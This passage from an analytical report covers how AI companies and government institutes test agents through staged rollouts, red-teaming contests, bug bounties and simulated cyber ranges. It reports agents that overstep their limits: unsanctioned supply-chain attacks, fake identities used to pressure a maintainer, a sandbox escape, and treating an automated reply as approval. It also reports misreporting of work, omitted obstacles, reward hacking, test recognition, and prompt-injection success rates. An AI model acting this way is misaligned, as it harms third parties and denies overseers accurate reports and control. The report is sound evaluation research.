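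A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon saw it as a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular system even though this slowed its own research. Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, rejected both alarmism and complacency and trusted careful measurement, monitoring, an engineering mentality and transparency. Both defended the pause before Mowshowitz published his post, so neither addressed his objection. Mowshowitz nonetheless agreed with roon about the pause.

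Patches sometimes fix more than the fault that prompted them. OpenAI reported that improving the model on evaluations built from incidents also made it behave more safely in actual use. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible security tasks, along with a tempting chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Production safeguards blocked nothing in these tests, so the model itself had changed, as Mowshowitz wanted.

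But the test was modelled on a fault that OpenAI already knew about. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran different simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Astra may have become less prone to one kind of misbehaviour and more prone to others, or the results may differ because the tasks and conditions did. A company cannot tell how widely a fix applies by testing the model only on the fault it fixed. Kutasov and colleagues had the same problem with blackmail, and needed tests unlike their training data to tell the methods apart.

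OpenAI partly accepts Mowshowitz's point. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that its monitoring cannot replace good alignment as models improve, and that it wants future models to behave well enough never to trigger the monitor. So they mostly disagree about whether to keep using a model until that happens. OpenAI chose to continue under supervision, which is reasonable only while the supervision can catch whatever the model does wrong next.

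### Whether staging can end in "no"

A staged rollout barely counts as a safety practice if every stage leads to the next. The 2025 pilots all led to wider access, and the long-running model returned within weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because OpenAI planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 and then decided not to.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which follows a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's safety team found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission. It also used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done.

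The model had improved in another respect by becoming less "lazy", OpenAI's term for stopping before a difficult task is finished. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off. An agent that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits it should respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model while investigating why the model had got worse at keeping to its limits.

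So a company can refuse to release even a flagship product with a launch month already chosen. Refusing was easier for OpenAI because it already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers lost an upgrade rather than a service. The company was also under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins and had just halted much of the work on its most capable models. A refusal without that scrutiny, with a competitor ahead and nothing else to sell, would be stronger evidence. The decision also came from internal testing before any customer had the model, so it shows the value of the tests more than of the pilots.

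The refusal applied to only one model, not the whole GPT-6.1 series. OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol and, on 26 October, published a safety card for GPT-6.1 Terra. The refusal lasted seven weeks, if we count GPT-6.2 Astra as the replacement. In the meantime, OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reported.

It is doubtful that those seven weeks fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, in which both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, particularly in agentic work. That suggests OpenAI may have dealt with GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authority, at least as far as the tests could detect it. But the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons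 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

Failing to mention an obstacle may be a milder fault than claiming to have done work that was not done. The summary compares GPT-6.2 with the released GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model, so it does not show how much of the original fault remained. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust. OpenAI said it was investigating why the models omitted the obstacles, according to Infobae, and released them in the meantime.

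## Adversarial tests: red-teaming and bug bounties for agents

Red-teamers try to cause failures rather than wait for them to appear during a staged rollout. Companies readily applied red-teaming to agents and used many more testers. OpenAI engaged just over 50 outside experts to test GPT-4. Gray Swan (2026), which runs public contests in breaking AI models, says its community includes more than 23,000 red-teamers.

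### How OpenAI red-teamed GPT-4

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting specialists in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare to test early versions of GPT-4, including one with few safeguards. They guessed which areas were most dangerous, looked for harmful output there, and tried again after OpenAI added protections. OpenAI acknowledged that the group was biased towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably towards risks that academics and AI companies were already considering.

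OpenAI also wrote prompts designed to elicit hate speech, advice on self-harm and other banned content. Classifiers and human reviewers then checked the model's answers for it. OpenAI had chosen kinds of content that could do harm in any context, so scoring was simple and depended only on the text, not on how anyone would use it.

As part of the exercise, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of abilities relevant to future agents. The center examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

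### What testers have to build for an agent

An agent's text output alone does not show whether it has done harm. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted instruction makes it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

This scenario comes from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had to simulate inboxes, online shops, code repositories and booking systems for the agents to work in. Each scenario starts partway through a task for an honest user, and the attacker controls one piece of outside material the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action. A language model then grades the agent's final message, usually on whether the message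 hid the attack from the user. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

Checking actions is in one way more reliable than grading text, because the agent either made the forbidden tool call or did not. But the test's designers must choose that call in advance, and a program that checks only for it will miss any other damage the agent does. The experts who tested GPT-4 could recognise an unexpected kind of harm when they read it.

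Companies also sell automated red-teaming. *GreyZone* (2026) presents a benchmark for evaluating these services, with ten applications and 46 attack scenarios. Its first two case studies showed that the agent's replies alone are not enough to determine whether an attack worked.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran what was then the largest public contest of this kind in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Dziemian and colleagues describe the contest's main successor.

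| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attacks allowed | By the user or through planted material | Through planted material only |

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the similar rates don't rule out progress, because the models, scenarios and rules all differed. In the earlier contest, in 2025, participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario at least once. In the later one, no attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

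The 2025 results also separate misuse by the user from attacks that redirect the agent through planted instructions. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the attack succeeded.

| What the attacker wanted | Attack by the user | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |

When users attacked agents directly, the agents took prohibited actions about as rarely as they wrote prohibited content. Instructions planted in third-party text worked much more often than users' attacks, especially when the goal was an action. We would expect this if chatbots gave developers little practice in handling text from third parties. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants chose what to attack and the scenarios differed between rows.

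Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different failure rates. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation between scores on a difficult science exam and resistance to attack, but with so few models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 did about equally well on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

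Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think robustness depends mostly on how a developer trains its models. If so, developers can train agents to resist redirection, but they can't count on general progress in AI to make agents more robust.

For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so nobody was close to running out of attacks that worked. The 44 attacks selected from those that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models, 44% to 81% of the time. Different companies' agents therefore share weaknesses, and a customer who uses one company's agent to check another's gets less protection than if the two agents failed independently.

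Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers would usually have to guess, but they can also spread an attack over a long conversation. Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often in longer conversations.

The organisers were not fully independent of the companies whose models they tested. AI companies sponsored both contests, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the 2026 study. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. To limit bias, the organisers of the later contest hid the models' names from participants.

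### One attempt or a hundred

Companies now publish some of their own injection rates, but some disclose more than others. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic gave rates for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave one score for one kind, Meta had one test of agent tasks, and Google published none.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. In a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack broke through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts the attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

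1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup> ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99%

The model held up much better over a hundred attempts than its single-attempt rate would predict if the attempts were independent. Presumably some scenarios were easy to break and others nearly impossible, so attackers who had failed many times were mostly working on the hard ones. A single-attempt rate therefore poorly predicts what a persistent attacker can do.

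The hundred-attempt rate applies to an attacker determined to break into one company's agent. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to an attacker who plants instructions on a popular web page, where every agent that reads the page is a new attempt. At a rate of 4.7%, the instructions would hijack about 470 of every 10,000 agents that read the page.

How well a model resists attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also resisted attacks through chat better than attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show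 Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

Later models resisted attacks better. In a general Gray Swan test, 15 attempts were enough to break Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and Opus 5 in 2.0%. No attack worked against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that developers may never fully solve the problem.

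### The Chrome pilot, before and after

Anthropic's browser extension has the longest public record of adversarial testing for a single product. Before the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases based on 29 attack scenarios. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the result Anthropic got after adding safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic reported much better results with Opus 4.5 but cautioned that the remaining risk was meaningful. It then published the results of a harder test in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

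| Agent | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, without safeguards | August 2025 | 23.6% |
| Pilot, with safeguards | August 2025 | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, with safeguards | November 2025 | about 1% |
| Opus 4.5, without safeguards | Harder test, 2026 | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with the November safeguards | Harder test, 2026 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, without safeguards | Harder test, 2026 | 3.8% |
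| Opus 5, with the 2026 safeguards | Harder test, 2026 | 0% |

Willison (2025), a programmer and long-standing critic of agents' security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such a product without complete protection. But the 11.2% applied to a mode without the confirmations that the pilot used by default.

Opus 4.5's rate rose from about 1% to 16.7% with much the same safeguards, so the table does not show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. The rate rose mainly because professional red-teamers had supplied stronger attacks. Anthropic had also changed its grading and let the model reason before acting, and the harder test counted only attacks that the model encountered. The earlier 1% was accurate for its test but did not reliably predict how well better attackers could do.

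The rows for the harder test are easier to compare. Better training presumably accounts for much of the fall from 17.6% to 3.8%, since both figures are for models without added safeguards. The November safeguards made little difference to Opus 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic added a classifier that blocks any action that doesn't match the user's request. With this classifier and improved screening of web pages, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low in severity.

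The classifier is an external check of the kind Li and Zhao recommend. But Anthropic also used it to remove a safeguard, since Claude by default no longer asks the user before carrying out actions the classifier approves. Anthropic retired its original test because attacks had stopped succeeding, and the same could happen to the harder test. If it does, customers will depend on Anthropic finding better attackers to test with before criminals find attacks that work.

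### Why a good score in chat was little guide

A fixed set of attacks is also a poor test of how a model handles an attacker who adapts. Reflection, a company that publishes open-weight models, tested its own model and 12 others against both fixed and adaptive attacks. In the fixed test, each model continued a prepared episode in which the next step would be harmful. In the adaptive test, another language model played a malicious user who pursued a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. The table shows the results for five of the models, taken from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The chat column shows the average refusal rate across the 11 kinds of harm that the agent tests also covered. Answers that steered the user towards something safe count as refusals.

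| Model | Refused in chat | Complied as an agent, fixed test | Complied as an agent, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 90% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.9% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 77% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51% | 0.6% | 52.7% |

Nearly all the models looked safe on the fixed test, but their scores on the adaptive test varied widely. Across all 13 models, the adaptive scores were almost unrelated to the chat scores. For example, GPT-OSS-120B refused more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in chat, but as an agent it complied about ten times as often as DeepSeek did.

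The percentages are not comparable between columns because the two tests were strict in different ways. The adaptive test could count a step towards the harmful goal as a failure even if the model later refused, while the chat test counted a vague answer to a harmful request as a failure. This difference does not explain why the models changed order. A company that chose a model for its agent based on its refusals in chat could easily choose badly.

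Red-teaming also supplies attacks for training, but training on a larger collection can leave a model less resistant than training on a smaller one. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at three universities had two automated tools attack the same small model on 560 practice tasks. One tool succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while the other succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks that were known weak spots. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

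That difference could be chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few attacks, so a larger collection added little variety. A vendor that reports testing against thousands of successful attacks may therefore have tested against only a few distinct ones. The researchers got better results by rewarding the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and teaching the agent to check that each action served the user's request. Attackers who kept revising for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

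### What companies pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders for valid reports of faults, so its rules show what a company counts as a fault. Early bounties for language models paid people to make the models produce forbidden text. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would make a guarded version of Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 participants found one. In a similar open challenge in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total.

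OpenAI used the same format when it launched ChatGPT agent. It offered vetted researchers $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Participants signed non-disclosure agreements, which kept their findings from other developers. The format suited that risk, since dangerous biological advice is harmful as text, but the bounty tested only what the agent would write, not its actions.

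In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty that covers agents' actions. Researchers can report planted text that makes an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful. They can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Reports of other harmful actions must show plausible and material harm. General jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI still runs private bounties for some of them. The announcement did not include reward amounts.

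OpenAI's bounty pays for an attack on a user's agent only if it works at least half the time. This rules out payouts for flukes, but it also excludes attacks that would do a lot of damage at scale. An attack that worked 2% of the time would not qualify, though it would hijack about 2,000 agents if 100,000 read the page containing it. The public competitions, by contrast, counted a single success.

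Some security vendors also offer prizes. Cato Networks promised $10,000 to each of the first three people to compromise an agent protected by its monitoring product. TechRadar's *This security company is offering $10,000* described the offer as partly a bid for publicity.

### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In nearly all these tests, somebody is trying to make the agent misbehave. But OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox to post its work on GitHub when nobody had attacked it, and staff discovered the problem only through extended internal use. A contest that gives the agent a single turn could not have reproduced this failure.

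Bug bounties give outsiders little reason to look for agents that exceed an honest user's instructions. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a valid issue in OpenAI's program must be one that an attacker can abuse and that OpenAI can fix through clear steps. A general tendency to exceed instructions may meet neither condition, even though the program's category of other harmful actions sounds broad enough to include an agent that opens every patient's file for an honest user. A researcher without access to the agent's long internal runs would also struggle to demonstrate the tendency.

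Red-teamers can test for overstepping in their simulated workplaces by removing the attacker and giving the agent a task with a tempting shortcut. Government testers have run such simulations. Gray Swan's public Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures reward hacking, in which an agent games the measure of success instead of completing the task. The five best models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, did this in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases.

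Reward hacking is an imperfect proxy for overstepping. An agent might falsify a test result without exceeding its permissions, or do good, honest work after reading files it should have left alone. Anthropic's action classifier could catch the second agent because it checks whether an action matches the request. But Anthropic tested the classifier against injection attacks, so its near-perfect results don't show how often it would stop an agent that oversteps without being attacked.

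## Government tests: pre-release access extended to agents

Companies commission most red-teaming and decide which results to publish. The leading developers also let government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, which provides an outside check. The institutes began when models mostly answered questions. They now test agents too, and those tests have produced some of the most worrying results of 2026, including an incident that the British testers caused.

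### Access by agreement

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. AISI says it had begun testing models before release by February 2024. That April it agreed to test models jointly with a similar US institute, which is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, reported that the memoranda gave the institute access to new models before and after public release but were not legally binding. The US testers planned to work with their British colleagues on suggestions for making the models safer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*.

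The two institutes published their first joint results in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Anthropic had released its model to the public in October, about four weeks before the institutes published their findings on it.

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it has renegotiated its earlier ones. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. CAISI can also test in classified settings. When NIST announced the agreements, it did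 not promise a minimum testing period or public results.

### From answers to actions

In September 2024, AISI said that a common way to assess a model quickly was to ask it hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. This suits a chat assistant, which produces only answers. AISI had also tested some agent abilities by then, but the US and British institutes learned more about agents' weaknesses once they began attacking the agents.

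In January 2025 the US institute published a study of how easily an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be hijacked by planted instructions. The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, including some from the UK institute, then devised new attacks, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Chrome extension in 2026, when stronger attacks brought back a problem that had seemed solved.

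OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and CAISI later tested the released version by attacking it. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws. An attacker who also hijacked the agent could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Over the same months, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT agent, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

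This is good evidence that government testing still works for agents, since outsiders found a serious fault and the company removed it. But CAISI found the flaws after the launch. Early access apparently helped by letting the testers learn how the product worked, but they needed more time than they had before release. The work also required expertise in both conventional software security and language models, because part of the problem was in the software around the agent.

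### Simulated networks

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a company. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better, since Mythos Preview's result alone is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

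AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the well-defended network of a company that does sensitive research, and AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

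| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are much more informative than three in ten. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra solves this range at least 78% of the time.

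It is less clear what the result means for real companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of AISI's own caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had a small network, no real users and no security team to notice an intruder. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than intended, though still no login credentials. However, AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or help from a person could improve on these results.

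The testers asked the models to break in, so high scores on a range are not evidence of bad behaviour. A developer can use them to judge how much depends on its other safeguards. The results also show how quickly a test can go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from earlier in 2026, never solved Zero Energy, while its successor solved it every time. A test is useless for comparing new models if they all fail it or all pass it, so AISI had little time in which Zero Energy could be used for that purpose.

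### Whether Astra kept to its instructions

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would stay within its assigned task. Several agents had recently attacked real systems while their developers were evaluating them. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers gave Astra similar evaluations but used other language models to simulate everything outside Astra, so that no action could reach a real person or computer. They also switched off the cyber classifiers, the programs that normally block hacking.

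The testers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra completed one against targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. During the attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive developers. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

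Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had reasoned that no person had written the reply. Asking for confirmation therefore offered little protection when nobody was there to say no. Companies increasingly want agents that can work unattended for hours, and those agents will often be in the same position.

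The difference between the models may partly reflect skill. An agent has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, and Astra is a better hacker than GPT-5.5. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed that its environment was simulated and behaved differently than it would on a real network.

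OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its safety overview, where it described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. This is the strongest case for independent testing in the record, because a customer who read only the overview would have had no reason to suspect that Astra overstepped more often than Sol in some situations.

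OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with its classifiers on, but AISI did not publish its independent findings until 28 September.

### When a test does harm

AISI had a particular reason to simulate everything. In July 2026 its own agents had attacked real people and organisations.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. They stopped all the runs within about an hour, but the misbehaviour had started three days earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

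In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

We calculate from AISI's figures that Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are weak evidence about how the two models compare, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so a single bad run may have led to others.

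AISI had deliberately let the agents use the internet, so they had not escaped from anything. No one had told them to deceive people. They were trying to finish a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not specifically told the agents to leave strangers on the internet alone, and explained that this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

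AISI had relied on a trained behaviour that failed. It had also gone on testing models without safeguards for too long. Removing a model's safeguards is fairly safe when the model can only write text, because only the testers read it. An agent without safeguards can affect people outside the test if it has a connection to the outside world. AISI admitted that it had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

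AISI then promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. The later Astra tests took place in simulation, and the Zero Energy agents had no internet access. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies issued similar guidance, a list of ten voluntary practices for anyone training or evaluating highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the list begins with technical controls such as giving an agent access only to what its task requires. This is the old security rule of least privilege, which Li and Zhao want developers to apply to agents.

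Safer tests may also be less realistic. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, as in the blackmail experiments. Testers therefore have to choose between a realistic test that might hurt someone and a harmless one that the model might recognise, a choice they seldom faced with chat assistants.

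### What is voluntary and what is law

Most of this testing depends on consent.

| Arrangement | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Voluntary | Tests before and after release |
| AISI's access to models | Voluntary | Tests before release, and of safeguards |
| White House testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary | Tests of advanced models' hacking abilities |
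| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Independent assessment of companies' safety controls |
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can evaluate models and restrict their sale |
| Illinois's audit duty | Law | Audits of developers |

The White House's framework is hard to assess because outsiders have not seen it. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use, or when testing would start. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The accord that leading companies signed later that month has a similar weakness, because the administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

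The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission would usually have to act after the model was already on sale.

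Illinois requires audits by law. An audit of procedures can show whether a company did what it promised, which none of the voluntary tests is designed to do. But it is a poor substitute for testing the model, because a company can follow its procedures and still release an agent that oversteps its authority.

### Who decides what the testers see

Voluntary access can disappear quickly. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic had already not provided AISI with one important model, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. By 11 October the White House had reportedly dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's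 testing of AI models* (2026). AISI's future access came into doubt and apparently recovered within a few weeks, without any change in law and for reasons that had little to do with the models' safety.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weaker position. It has no permanent director, and its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute the findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

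Unpublished tests can still make customers safer if CAISI finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. But outsiders cannot tell whether that happened or whether the developer ignored the finding and released the model anyway. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) similarly argues that the public should not have to accept AI systems entirely on faith in institutions.

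AISI, too, has an incentive to be gentle, since it relies on companies that could stop giving it access. So far it has published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself, which is some reassurance that it doesn't just say what the companies would like.

Testing time is also limited, which is partly why the two institutes called their first joint results preliminary. The problem is worse for agents. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took nearly two days, and AISI has found that agents can do more when given more computing power. Testers can carry out many runs at once, but the weeks before a launch are too short to build a range that takes five months. They have to rely on existing tests, which look for failures that somebody has already thought of. AISI considers its method of turning past incidents into tests promising, but it describes detecting wholly new failures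 as an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Models in use before release

Even a long and thorough test just before public launch would come too late to prevent harm during internal use. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox while only staff were using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. AISI concluded from its own incident that harm can come from capable agents in research settings, not only from people who misuse public products.

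Government testers have started to examine more of companies' internal systems. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, and in July 2026 AISI described its first lessons from red-teaming the monitors that companies use internally. Red-teaming these monitors tests a deployment practice directly, which is rare.

In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which evaluates AI models, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will study whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. These assessors can see training data, source code and monitoring systems, and can start work long before a launch date is set.

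They are likely to learn more than a government team that receives a nearly finished model. But OpenAI chose them, decides what they can see, and has not given them the power to stop a training run. The US agencies' voluntary practices also leave that decision to the company, recommending that developers start or resume a run only when senior leaders, who have the most to lose from a delay, are satisfied with the risk.

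## Enforcement records: usage rules and monitoring when the user delegates to an agent

Customers can use even a thoroughly tested model for fraud, so companies publish usage rules, monitor for violations and close violators' accounts. They developed this system for chat and have kept it for agents. The rules needed only modest changes, but monitoring agents required a new method. The enforcement figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish do not show how well that method works.

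### How enforcement worked for chat

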